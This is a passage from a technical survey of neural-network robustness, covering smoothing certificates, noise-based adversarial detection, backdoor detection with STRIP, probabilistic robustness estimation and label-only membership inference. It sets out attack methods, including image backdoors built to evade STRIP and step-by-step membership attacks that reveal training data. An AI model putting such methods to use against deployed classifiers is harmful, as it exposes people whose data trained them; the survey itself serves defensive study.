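If all 1,000 votes agree, the failing share is at most 0.0069, and the certificate covers any blur up to 4.3λ. Li and colleagues found that exponential noise certifies larger blurs than Gaussian noise does.

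Rotations don't add up this way, because the software interpolates between pixels each time it turns a picture. Turning a picture by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30 degrees once. The randomly rotated copies of an attacked picture are therefore not rotated copies of the original, so the shift argument fails.

Li and colleagues instead return to pixel noise and combine it with a grid of angles:

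1. Rotate the picture to each angle on the grid.
2. Take a Gaussian vote at each angle and compute its L2 radius.
3. Compute an upper limit on the L2 distance between a picture rotated by any angle in the range and the nearest picture on the grid.
4. If every vote has the correct winner and the smallest radius exceeds that distance, certify the whole range.

For example, if every radius is at least 0.5 and every rotated picture is within 0.3 of one on the grid, no angle in between can change the vote. The grid search of Engstrom and colleagues lacked this guarantee, so it could miss a narrow band of failures between two tested angles.

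The third step needs a limit on how fast the picture can change as it turns. Li and colleagues derive one from the brightness differences between adjoining pixels and each pixel's distance from the centre. They then compare pictures on a second, finer grid, which tightens the limit without further queries to the classifier. The votes could still take 5.6 million queries for a single picture in one CIFAR-10 calculation, which used 556 angles and up to 10,000 copies at each. Their program avoids many of these queries by stopping at each angle once the radius is clearly large enough.

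The table shows the results on 500 ImageNet pictures. The attacks in the last two columns search for the most damaging transformation within the same limits. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of the unchanged pictures correctly.

| Change | Certified accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of the vote under attack | Accuracy of an ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, squared width up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
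| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Rotation, ±30 degrees | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Rescaling, ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

For blur and brightness, the vote is far more robust than the ordinary network, and nearly all the inputs it classifies correctly under attack are certified. For rotation, it is about as accurate under attack as the ordinary network, and for rescaling it is clearly worse, so in these cases the only gain is the proof. The vote did better on CIFAR-10. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, it had 63.6% certified and 69.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 21.4% for an ordinary network.

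A certificate also doesn't establish that the transformed copies keep their meaning. Li and colleagues certified 90.6% of MNIST digits against the same range of blur they used for ImageNet. At the top of that range, the blur has a standard deviation of six pixels in a picture 28 pixels wide, and many people would probably struggle to read the digit.

### Removing the noise before the vote

Training a network for each noise level takes a lot of computation, and most developers would prefer to use an existing one. In 2020 Salman and colleagues proposed putting a denoiser in front of an existing classifier to clean each noisy copy before the classifier sees it. The certificate remains valid because the theorem holds for any f, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser, which removed the need to train one.

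Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, explain how this works and where it goes wrong. A diffusion model learns to estimate the noise in a picture at many different noise levels. The method selects the level that matches σ, estimates the noise once and subtracts it. Running the model's usual sequence of small steps would be slower and would let errors build up. If ε is now the noise before scaling by σ and ε̂ is the model's estimate of it, the cleaned picture is

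x + σ · (ε − ε̂)

The formula would return the original x if the estimate were perfect, but it multiplies any error in the estimate by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the cleaned copies moved further from the originals as σ increased, both in pixel distance and on a measure of visual similarity. The classifier then receives pictures unlike those it was trained on, a problem known as covariate shift. This can't make a certificate false, but it reduces the winning class's share of the votes and so shrinks the certified radius.

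To fix this, they train the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes. For each training picture, they start from random noise and adjust it in small steps, much as PGD does, to make the denoised picture as hard as possible to classify. They report higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The classifier again needs extra training, which makes using a ready-made denoiser less convenient, but this takes less computation than retraining the diffusion model.

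### Certified robustness can depend on luck in training

Certified accuracy describes one trained network, and training starts from a random seed. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* tests how much the seed affects certified accuracy. The study uses formal verification instead of voting. A program analyses the network and tries to prove that no change to the input within an L∞ limit alters the network's answer.

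The study trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, and tried to verify each on the same 100 digits. The standard deviation of their accuracies was only 0.057 percentage points. With a limit of 0.007, the program certified 54.3% of the digits on average, but the standard deviation across networks was 28.9 points, and the reported gap between the best and worst networks was 83 points. For networks that detect frost in photographs of Mars, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points.

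By comparison, 11 earlier papers on certified robustness claimed improvements of about 2 to 10 points, and none gave confidence intervals. Some of those improvements could therefore reflect a lucky seed. Choosing the luckiest network isn't a reliable solution either. When the study split the 100 pictures in half, robustness on one half predicted robustness on the other very well for MNIST, but the correlation was as low as 0.31 for the Mars pictures.

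The networks were small and had no special training for robustness. The program also had only five minutes per picture, so a failure to certify doesn't mean an adversarial example exists. Votes over networks trained on noise may vary less or more. We can't tell which from the 99.9% confidence of a voting certificate, because it covers only the randomness in drawing the copies, not in training the network.

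### Detecting adversarial examples by their response to noise

Noisy copies can also be used, with less computation, to flag suspicious inputs while keeping the original classifier. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, found that counting how often the class changes under noise doesn't work in general, even though many of Cao and Gong's adversarial digits returned to the correct class. When Roth and colleagues added small to moderate noise to adversarial pictures, the probability of the true class rose faster than that of the strongest other class, but it never became the highest.

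Roth and colleagues add noise to many copies of a picture and measure how much, on average, each other class's score rises relative to the predicted class's. They compare this average with the usual rise for that pair of classes on clean pictures. Suppose the classifier predicts "airplane" and noise raises the relative score of "bird" by an average of 2.0. If the usual rise is 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the measured rise is more than four standard deviations above normal, and the test flags the picture as a bird that someone has altered. The test needs the classifier's scores, not just its labels.

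Closeness to the boundary doesn't explain these results, because the adversarial pictures were farther from the nearest boundary on average (0.37) than the clean ones (0.27). Roth and colleagues mostly used PGD with a fixed limit, which can push a picture well past the boundary, while the attack in Cao and Gong's measurement stops as soon as it succeeds. Roth and colleagues suggest that an adversarial change is closely fitted to one picture, so random noise partly undoes it.

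The table gives their detection rates on CIFAR-10. A false alarm is a clean picture that the test flags.

| Network | Attack | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large residual network | PGD | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| Seven-layer network | Carlini–Wagner | 91.6% | 4.8% |
| Large residual network | PGD adapted to the test | 71.4% | 4.5% |

On five ImageNet networks, the test detected at least 99.6% of PGD examples, with false-alarm rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. If only one picture in 10,000 is adversarial, even a false-alarm rate of 0.2% produces about 20 false alarms for each real attack.

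The last row of the table shows how much depends on what the attacker knows. Roth and colleagues designed that attack, and it raised the share of missed examples from about 1% to 29%. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), other researchers later built another attack specifically for this test and exposed flaws in it. They blamed the common misconception that a test which works on certain adversarial examples will work on all of them. A valid voting certificate doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every change within its radius, whatever attack produces it.

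### Backdoors that make a prediction too stable

A backdoor has the opposite warning sign, a prediction that changes too little. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends the incoming picture with other pictures chosen at random. These copies are not semantic neighbours, because a handwritten 8 blended with a 3 may no longer look like either. A sound classifier should therefore give varying answers, but if a backdoor mark forces one class whatever else the picture shows, the answer stays the same.

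In their introductory example, Gao and colleagues put a small square in the corner of 600 training digits and labelled them all 7. The trained network classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly, and 99.86% of digits with the square as 7. Its predictions varied when they blended a clean 8 with four other digits, but were all 7 when they added the square to the same 8 before blending.

STRIP measures this variation by entropy, which is zero when the predictions are certain and all the same, and rises as they spread over more classes. It flags an input whose entropy is below a threshold. The defender sets the threshold using clean pictures, for example so that 1% of them trigger a false alarm. This requires neither the network's parameters nor an example of the mark. At that setting, the test missed fewer than 1% of marked inputs overall. On CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, Gao and colleagues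 report settings with no misses and no false alarms. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends the test to other kinds of data, which is possible because the test uses only the model's outputs.

STRIP relies on the attacker's mark working on any picture. The model-reuse attack of Ji and colleagues targets only one picture and its close copies. Blending that picture with others would probably take it outside the affected region, so its predictions would vary like those of a clean picture and STRIP would miss it.

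Attackers can also design backdoors to evade the test. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes one that gave marked and clean inputs nearly identical entropy, so a threshold on entropy could no longer separate them. Accuracy on clean inputs was 97.36%, compared with 99.12% for a backdoor designed without STRIP in mind, and the attack's success rate was 95.16%, compared with 99.97%.

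## Estimating the share of neighbours that fail, from 2019

A voting classifier uses random copies of an input to choose an answer or certify a distance. From 2019, researchers also worked on measuring the failure rate, including rates as low as one in a million. A camera that classifies 30 frames a second processes a million frames in about nine hours, so a system in constant use may encounter even failures this rare.

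### What the probability counts

These methods estimate probabilistic robustness. For an input x with true class y, it is

PR(x) = P(f(x′) = y), where x′ is drawn from Pr(· | x)

Pr(· | x) is a stated distribution of neighbours, such as uniform noise of up to 8/255 in each pixel value. PR(x) is also an expectation, the average over this distribution of a score that is 1 if the classifier gets a neighbour right and 0 if not. Neighbour accuracy, which Zhong and colleagues computed from about 50 copies, is a rough estimate of PR(x).

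Papers differ in which neighbours they count. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a guide to the field, counts those whose prediction is unchanged. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, counts those whose prediction is correct. As with agreement rate and neighbour accuracy, the choice matters only for pictures that the classifier gets wrong without noise. *PRBench* leaves those pictures out when averaging over a test set.

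### How many copies a tester needs

Suppose a tester draws n independent neighbours and a share p̂ of them fail, while the true failure rate is p. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−2nε²)

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, the number of queries n must be at least ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), which rounds up to 18,445. This number doesn't depend on the picture size, the network or the shape of the decision boundary. Halving the error takes four times as many queries.

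Hoeffding's inequality holds for all failure rates, including those near 50%, where estimates vary most, so its bound is looser than necessary when failures are rare. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in 18,445 draws can therefore put the rate below about 0.016% with 95% confidence.

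Plain sampling still needs a great many draws when failures are very rare. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million draws without a failure. If the rate is one in a million, estimating it with a typical error of 10% takes about 100 million draws.

### Reaching rare failures in stages

Zhao credits Webb and colleagues with introducing the first black-box estimator of probabilistic robustness, in 2019. It uses adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. The method needs the classifier's scores to measure how close each copy is to failing. A convenient measure is the margin, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the correct class's score. If a picture of a bird scores 0.80 for "bird" and 0.12 for "airplane", the highest-scoring wrong class, the margin is −0.68. It rises above zero when the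 classifier makes an error.

The method might run as follows, with invented numbers:

1. Draw 1,000 noisy copies of the picture and compute their margins.
2. Find the level that the top 100 exceed, say −0.55. A random copy exceeds this level with a probability of about 0.1.
3. Discard the other 900 copies and replace them with duplicates of the top 100.
4. Move every copy by a series of small random steps, undoing any step that takes it below the level. A standard acceptance rule, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, keeps the copies distributed like the original noise, restricted to the region above the level.
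5. Find the level that the top 100 of these copies exceed, and continue until the level reaches zero.

The failure rate is the product of the shares. If there are six stages and the share is 0.1 at each, the rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The method is called "adaptive" because the program picks the levels as it runs.

If the copies at each stage were independent, 1,000 copies per stage would give a typical error of about 23% of the true rate. With 20 random steps per copy, the six stages take about 100,000 queries. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million queries for the same accuracy.

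However, splitting works well only if the margin rises gradually on the way to a failure. If all the errors lie in a small pocket surrounded by confident correct answers, the copies with the highest margins may be far from it. The program would then search in the wrong place and report a failure rate that is far too low.

Later estimators needed less computation. Zhao describes a 2021 variant based on a "last particle" method, which replaces only the worst copy in each round, and a 2023 method that uses gradients to move the copies more efficiently but needs white-box access. PROVEN, another white-box method, bounds the network's output between two linear functions and uses them to derive a limit on the failure rate.

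### Estimators for rotations and other transformations

Most of this work concerns pixel noise. Of the 15 entries in Zhao's table of estimators, only two cover image transformations such as rotations and shifts. Both date from 2022 and use plain sampling, which is often enough for these transformations because random rotations and shifts cause many failures, as Engstrom and colleagues found.

One of them, PRoA, uses an adaptive form of Hoeffding's inequality, which helps when a tester wants to confirm that the failure rate is below a tolerance of, say, 5%. If the true rate is 1%, about 940 copies will usually be enough to confirm this at 95% confidence, but if it is 4%, the tester needs about 15,000. The tester doesn't know the rate beforehand and would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Checking an ordinary interval after every copy raises the risk of a wrong conclusion, because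 each check is another chance to be misled by luck. The adaptive form uses somewhat wider intervals that remain valid whenever the tester stops.

The other method, CC-Cert, uses the Cramér–Chernoff inequality, which holds for any quantity Z and any positive t:

P(Z ≥ a) ≤ e^(−ta) · E[e^(tZ)]

For example, Z could measure how far a rotation moves the classifier's scores, and a could be the shift needed to change the top class. The right-hand side is then an upper bound on the failure rate, and the tester can estimate it from the scores even if no sampled copy fails. But the estimate of the average E[e^(tZ)] may be too low if the sample misses a few very large shifts.

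### Random failures and deliberate ones

Researchers disagree about whether a failure rate is the right measure. Zhao argues that worst-case tests are often unnecessary for large models in benign settings, where the operator needs the risk to be acceptably low, not zero. Safety engineers already rate an emergency shutdown system by its probability of failure each time it has to act. A failure rate over realistic neighbours can feed into such a calculation, but knowing only that an adversarial example exists does not provide a rate.

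From a security standpoint, the objection to random sampling is that an attacker does not choose changes at random. Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value, and it classified 97.6% of the noisy copies correctly. Under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, its accuracy was zero. We should expect both results, because in high dimensions random changes are much less harmful than worst-case ones.

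An attacker limited to random noise can also improve their odds by trying repeatedly. If 2% of a picture's neighbours fail, an attacker who submits 100 of them at random has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

Zhao links worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which kind of robustness a given system needs. If a microscope's stage vibrates, nobody is choosing the vibration to fool the classifier, so the failure rate is the more useful figure. Somebody may well choose an input to fool a face-recognition lock, so the lock needs a worst-case test even if its failure rate is low.

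Even in a benign setting, the classifier's failure rate is not the same as the system's. Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups and human operators. To estimate the system's failure rate, engineers would have to work out which misclassifications cause a dangerous failure and how often the inputs that lead to them occur in use. Zhao considers finding a rigorous method for this an open problem.

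### When nobody knows the distribution

The benign case assumes that the tester knows how the noise is distributed, which affects the result a good deal. With a noise limit of 0.12, the same ordinary network had a probabilistic robustness of 47.1% for uniform noise, 30.6% for Gaussian noise and 29.8% for Laplace noise, which has more extreme values.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that testers rarely have the evidence to choose among such distributions. They consider a whole set of distributions and take the lowest probability that any of them gives:

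NPPR(x) = the minimum, over all distributions ω in the set, of P(f(x + ε) = y), where ε is drawn from ω

If the set contains every distribution within the noise limit, the minimum equals the worst case, because one of those distributions puts all its weight on an adversarial example. A smaller set gives a value between the worst case and the usual estimate.

To search the set, Wang and colleagues describe the noise as a mixture of bell curves with learnable centres, widths and weights. Their program draws a coarse noise pattern, enlarges it to the size of the picture and squeezes it to fit the noise limit. It then adjusts the mixture so that the noise reduces the correct class's lead as much as possible on the training pictures. It adds fresh noise from the finished mixture to the test pictures and measures how often the classifier is right. The table gives their results for a CIFAR-10 network,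 counting only pictures that the network classified correctly without noise.

| Kind of noise | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 99.7% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| Learned, the same for every picture | 97.5% | 91.1% | 73.3% |
| Learned, may depend on the class | 95.6% | 86.5% | 64.9% |
| Learned, may depend on the picture | 98.7% | 95.0% | 84.2% |
| Learned, may depend on both | 96.8% | 91.0% | 76.3% |
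| PGD attack | 34.9% | 6.3% | 0.05% |

Wang and colleagues call the estimate conservative, and it is much lower than the figure for uniform noise. But the fourth row shows that it isn't a reliable minimum. Noise that may depend on the picture can also ignore it, so its true minimum can't be higher than the minimum for noise that is the same everywhere. Yet at the largest limit, the estimate is 84.2% for the first kind and 73.3% for the second. Some picture-dependent noise is therefore harsher than the noise the search found. The search either missed the minimum by at least 10.9 points or found noise that worked on the training pictures but not on the test pictures.

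The learned noise is also not based on any real camera, because the program learns only from pictures and the classifier's responses to them. An engineer with recordings of actual sensor noise could use them to restrict the set, and the resulting minimum would be more informative.

### Which training methods help

*PRBench* covers 229 models, trained with 13 methods on 7 datasets and 10 network designs. Six of the methods are forms of adversarial training, including training on PGD examples. Others aim at probabilistic robustness. The simplest adds random noise to each training picture. CVaR draws several noisy copies of each picture and trains on those with the highest loss. A newer method, AT-PR, starts from PGD examples and picks the one surrounded by the largest ball in which every input fails, since correcting it should remove the most failures.

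The table gives results for one network design on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise. The last column is the difference in probabilistic robustness between training and test images at the smaller noise limit, so a method with a low number generalises well.

| Training | Accuracy, unchanged pictures | Accuracy under AutoAttack | PR, noise up to 0.03 | PR, noise up to 0.12 | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
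| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 6.2 |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 4.8 |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 3.9 |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 11.4 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 11.7 |

Adversarial training usually improved both kinds of robustness, and its advantage in random noise grew with the noise limit. Random-noise training and CVaR kept more accuracy on unchanged pictures and generalised better, but gave no protection against strong attacks. The CVaR network kept 41.8% accuracy against ten steps of PGD, but AutoAttack reduced this to zero. AT-PR did well on both kinds of robustness but was slow to train. One pass through the training data took 160 seconds, compared with 30 for PGD training and 3 for random-noise training.

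PGD's 99.6% on test pictures plus a gap of 11.4 points would exceed 100%, so the gaps, unlike the other figures, can't be based only on correctly classified pictures. They probably include the ordinary fall in accuracy from training to test pictures, which is large for adversarial training.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods for probabilistic robustness, because adversarial training already provides it. Their conclusion depends heavily on leaving out the pictures that a network gets wrong without noise. They exclude these because a network that is "robustly wrong" has no robustness worth measuring. That is a good reason not to count such pictures as successes, but users will still encounter them, and they could be counted as failures instead.

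Multiplying each network's accuracy by its probabilistic robustness gives a rough estimate of the share of noisy copies it classifies correctly across all test pictures. The estimate is slightly too low, since noise occasionally corrects a mistake. With noise up to 0.03, it is about 93% for random-noise training and 84% for PGD, which reverses their order by probabilistic robustness alone. With noise up to 0.12, PGD leads by 80% to 66%, but a network that Zhang and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise also reaches 80%, with far better accuracy on unchanged pictures. For a user who expects only mild random noise, adversarial training looks like a poor choice.

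### One number for the whole classifier

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, propose a measure that does count those initial mistakes: tower robustness, the probability that the classifier is right about a random neighbour of a random input. The name comes from the tower law, by which the average of the pictures' individual averages equals the overall average. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, they could guarantee a tower robustness of over 90.6% for CVaR but only slightly above 80% for PGD. *PRBench* ranks the two in the opposite order, and the treatment of initial mistakes probably explains most of the difference.

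Mu and Lim designed the measure partly to avoid tolerances. A common alternative is the share of pictures whose failure rate is below some tolerance, but a generous tolerance inflates this score. In *PRBench*, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores 89.8% with a tolerance of 1% and 95.0% with a tolerance of 10%.

A score of this kind still puts limits on tower robustness. If a share q of the pictures have a failure rate of at most κ, then

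q · (1 − κ) ≤ tower robustness ≤ 1 − κ · (1 − q)

With q = 90% and κ = 1%, tower robustness lies between 89.1% and 99.9%. Mu and Lim widen these limits to allow for mistakes in deciding which pictures meet the tolerance. The limits can also account for pictures for which a formal proof rules out any failure, so a tester can combine proofs with sampling.

A tester who needs only the average, tower robustness, can estimate it with much less work by drawing one random neighbour for each of 10,000 random test pictures. The estimate is within 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. The tolerance score is more useful for checking whether failures are spread evenly across pictures or concentrated in a few.

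### Blurred tissue slides

Failure rates suit medical imaging because poor microscope focus is a more common problem there than deliberate attacks. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* applies the *PRBench* procedure to PathMNIST, a collection of 107,180 images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. It replaces pixel noise with six kinds of corruption that can occur in practice.

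| Corruption | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| Defocus | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Changes in brightness, two settings | 62.8% and 76.8% | 67.9% and 77.0% |
| Changes in colour saturation | 77.0% | 76.9% |

ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of the unchanged images correctly, so a hospital that checked only this accuracy would miss a serious weakness. The larger ResNet-50 was more accurate on unchanged images but hardly better on images with motion blur.

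These rates are hard to apply to a real laboratory. The study doesn't state how strong each corruption was or how often a microscope produces blur of that strength, and a milder mixture would give higher rates. It also reports no check by pathologists. If motion blur hides the structures that distinguish two kinds of tissue, a classifier that guesses wrong has failed at something a doctor couldn't do either, and the right response may be to take the picture again.

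### Using disagreement to flag doubtful predictions

A system could also use neighbours to decide when to hand a case to a person. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (Singh, Keane and Pakrashi, 2026) combines neighbours with a second sign of uncertainty, disagreement between models that are about equally accurate.

In their example, a university runs ten such models on each application. All ten accept Alice, and would still accept her if her grade average were 0.01 higher or lower. Five accept Mike and five reject him. All ten accept Mary, whose average is only 0.01 above Mike's. If the university checked only the original applications, Mary would seem as clear a case as Alice, although a tiny change in her grades would split the models.

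RAD trains 25 decision trees on random resamples of the same data. For each new record, it makes 99 neighbours by moving part of the way towards one of the ten most similar training records, and asks every tree about all 100 points. It then computes two scores, each corrected for agreement by chance, so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance:

- Model-space consistency measures how far the trees agree with one another on each point.
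- Feature-space consistency measures how far each tree keeps its answer from point to point.

If 13 trees accept every neighbour and 12 reject every neighbour, feature-space consistency is 1 and model-space consistency is about 0. The trees put the boundary in different places, and more training data might resolve the difference. If all 25 trees accept the same 50 neighbours and reject the other 50, the scores are reversed. The trees all put the boundary through the neighbourhood, and the input may simply be borderline.

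Singh and colleagues flag a prediction if either score is below 0.5. Flagged predictions were about as accurate as guessing, while the rest had an average accuracy of 0.91. These neighbours are not meant to preserve the label, because a similar training record may belong to another class. A changed answer therefore signals doubt but can't be counted as an error, so the scores don't estimate probabilistic robustness.

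Using neighbours brought no clear improvement over a simpler method, which applies the same 25 trees to the original record alone and so makes 25 predictions instead of 2,500. Singh and colleagues withheld the most doubtful predictions first and measured accuracy on the remainder, averaged over every possible cut-off. On 17 real datasets, RAD beat the simpler method on 11 and lost on 6, a difference that was not statistically significant. On MNIST, where RAD made its neighbours with an autoencoder, the simpler method scored 0.965 and RAD 0.910.

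## Inferring training data from the answers on neighbours, from 2020

A classifier is usually more stable around its training examples than around new ones. An outsider can use this difference to work out whether a given example was in the training data, which is called membership inference. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a network on cancer patients to predict their response to a drug, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person has cancer.

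Early attacks used the classifier's confidence scores, which tend to be higher for training examples. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021, circulated from 2020) showed that labels are enough if the attacker also queries neighbours. At about the same time, *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (Li and Zhang, 2021) reached the same conclusion by measuring the distance to the decision boundary.

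### Why distance reveals membership

The simplest label-only attack needs one query. The attacker guesses "member" if the classifier gets the example right and "non-member" if it doesn't. If half the candidates are members, the share of correct guesses is

½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

A network that classifies 100% of its training pictures and 50% of new ones correctly therefore gives the attacker 75% accuracy. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this the gap attack and use it as their baseline. The attack can't tell a training picture from a new picture that the classifier also gets right.

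The distance to the boundary can. For a linear classifier with two classes and weights w, an input with a score of h lies at a distance of

ln(h / (1 − h)) / ‖w‖

With ‖w‖ = 2, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of 1.47, and a score of 0.60 to a distance of 0.20. An attacker who can use labels to measure the distance has in effect recovered the hidden score. Neural networks aren't linear, but Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected a similar relation to hold for them.

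Li and Zhang's measurements support this. For one heavily overfitted CIFAR-10 network, the change needed to alter the prediction had an average L2 length of 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members. They also computed certified radii from noisy copies for 24 networks, and the average radius was larger for members in 23 of them, though sometimes only slightly (for example, 0.1036 compared with 0.1032). These radii describe a vote over noisy copies, so they are only indirect evidence about the original network's boundary.

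### Deciding from shifted and rotated copies

The neighbour attack of Choquette-Choo and colleagues has four steps:

1. Train a shadow model, an imitation of the target, on similar data. The attacker knows which examples went into it.
2. Query the shadow model on members, non-members and their neighbours, and record which answers are right.
3. Train a small classifier to recognise members from the pattern of right and wrong answers.
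4. Query the target on the candidate and its neighbours, and give the resulting pattern to that classifier.

For rotations, the attacker queries the original and two copies, one turned r degrees in each direction, which makes three queries. For shifts, the attacker queries the original and every copy whose horizontal and vertical movements add up to d pixels, which makes 4d + 1 queries.

Here are two invented pictures with d = 1. Suppose we use the shadow model to choose a rule that calls a picture a member if at least four of the five answers are right.

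| Copy | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | right | right |
| One pixel to the left | right | right |
| One pixel to the right | right | wrong |
| One pixel up | right | right |
| One pixel down | right | wrong |
| Decision | member (5 of 5) | non-member (3 of 5) |

The gap attack would classify both pictures as members of the training data. The share of right answers, used here to infer membership, is the same neighbour accuracy that Zhong and colleagues used to find fragile pictures.

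The decision can easily be wrong. Suppose 80% of members and 45% of non-members pass this test. If half the candidates are members, the decision is right 67.5% of the time, and a picture that passes has a 64% chance of being a member. If only one candidate in ten is a member, that chance falls to 16%. Both groups tested their attacks on equal mixes of members and non-members, so an attacker who faces mostly non-members would make many more false accusations than expected from the published figures.

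### Measuring the distance by search

In the other approach, the attacker uses a boundary-search attack such as HopSkipJumpAttack to find the nearest copy that the classifier gets wrong, and guesses "member" if the distance exceeds a threshold. An example that the classifier already gets wrong has a distance of zero. If the search finds failures at distances of 1.4 for picture A and 0.3 for picture B, a threshold of 0.8 gives the same two decisions as before.

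The table shows the attack accuracy that Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured. They trained the target networks on 30,000 pictures from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on 1,000 digits from MNIST. The query counts are typical figures from their tests on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Queries per picture | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap attack | 1 | 83.5% | 53.2% |
| Rotated or shifted copies | 3 to 9 | 84.6% | 53.9% |
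| Boundary distance | about 2,500 | 88.0% | 57.8% |
| Shifted copies and boundary distance combined | about 12,500 | 89.2% | 58.7% |
| Confidence scores | 1 | 88.1% | 55.7% |

The boundary search matches the attack that uses confidence scores. The few shifted or rotated copies add only about a point to the gap attack, but they added three to four points on CIFAR-10 when the angles and shifts were well chosen. Rotations of 1 to 8 degrees and shifts of 1 to 2 pixels beat the baseline. Smaller changes rarely alter an answer, and larger ones cause errors on both members and non-members.

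Most of the 88.0% on CIFAR-100 comes from the gap attack, which scores 83.5% alone. That score implies that the networks were 67 percentage points more accurate on training pictures than on new ones, so they were badly overfitted. The researchers trained them on small samples, as earlier work had done, and left larger training sets to future work. All their attacks weakened as the training set grew.

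With fewer than 300 queries per picture, counting right answers on copies with random noise beat the boundary search, which needs more queries to measure the distance well. Noise also works on tabular data, where rotation doesn't apply. The attacker adds Gaussian noise to continuous values or flips yes-or-no entries at random. With 10,000 queries on a data set of shopping records, noise raised accuracy from the gap attack's 67.1% to 87.4%, slightly above the 86.1% from confidence scores. On census records, noise did not improve on the gap attack's 58.7%.

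Li and Zhang also showed that the attacker does not need a shadow model. They generated 100 images of random pixels, which are certain to be non-members, measured their boundary distances and used those distances to set the threshold. They report AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. With 131 queries per picture, the attack reached an AUC of 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100, and it stopped improving after about 2,500 queries. A limit on queries would therefore have to be very strict to work as a defence. At the prices that Choquette-Choo and colleagues cite, 2,500 queries cost about 25 cents.

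### Defences that work and one that makes things worse

Some defences disguise the scores. MemGuard, for example, adds carefully chosen noise to them without changing the top class. In tests by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, it cut the accuracy of the confidence attack on hospital records from 84.0% to 50.0%, which is no better than guessing. The noise attack still scored 80.3%, the same as without MemGuard, because it doesn't use the scores. The researchers call this kind of defence confidence masking and suggest a simple check for it. If a defence lowers the confidence attack's accuracy well below the gap attack's, it has probably hidden the information without removing it.

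To protect against label-only attacks, a developer has to stop the network from fitting its training examples so closely. Two methods consistently reduced leakage, even for unusual examples, which are easier targets. They were strong L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, and differentially private training, which limits the influence of each example and adds noise to the training steps. Both greatly reduced accuracy. Weakening the privacy noise enough to restore normal accuracy pushed ε above 100, which made the formal guarantee nearly meaningless. The guarantee is that adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, and a limit of e¹⁰⁰ allows almost any change.

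The best trade-off came from private training combined with transfer learning, in which the network first learns from other, non-private data. If the developer then trains only a new last layer, the attacks do no better than the gap attack.

Training on shifted copies, by contrast, can increase the leak. On CIFAR-10, training with shifts of up to five pixels raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. This weakened the confidence and boundary attacks but strengthened the shifted-copy attack, because the network had also learned the shifted versions of its training pictures, which made their neighbours stand out even more. The attack worked best when the attacker correctly guessed the size of the training shifts. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained on every possible shift to show the largest effect, so ordinary training with random shifts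 may leak less. A developer who trains on transformed pictures to improve robustness may still make the training data less private.

### When a transformed copy counts as a member

So far the attacker has held the exact training example. In practice, a company might train on original photographs while the attacker has only the compressed versions from a website. By the usual definition, a compressed copy is a non-member. Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Membership Inference Attack in Face of Data Transformations*, propose to count it as a member. If D is the training set and G is the set of transformations that preserve meaning, then x′ is a member whenever

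x′ = g(x) for some x in D and some g in G

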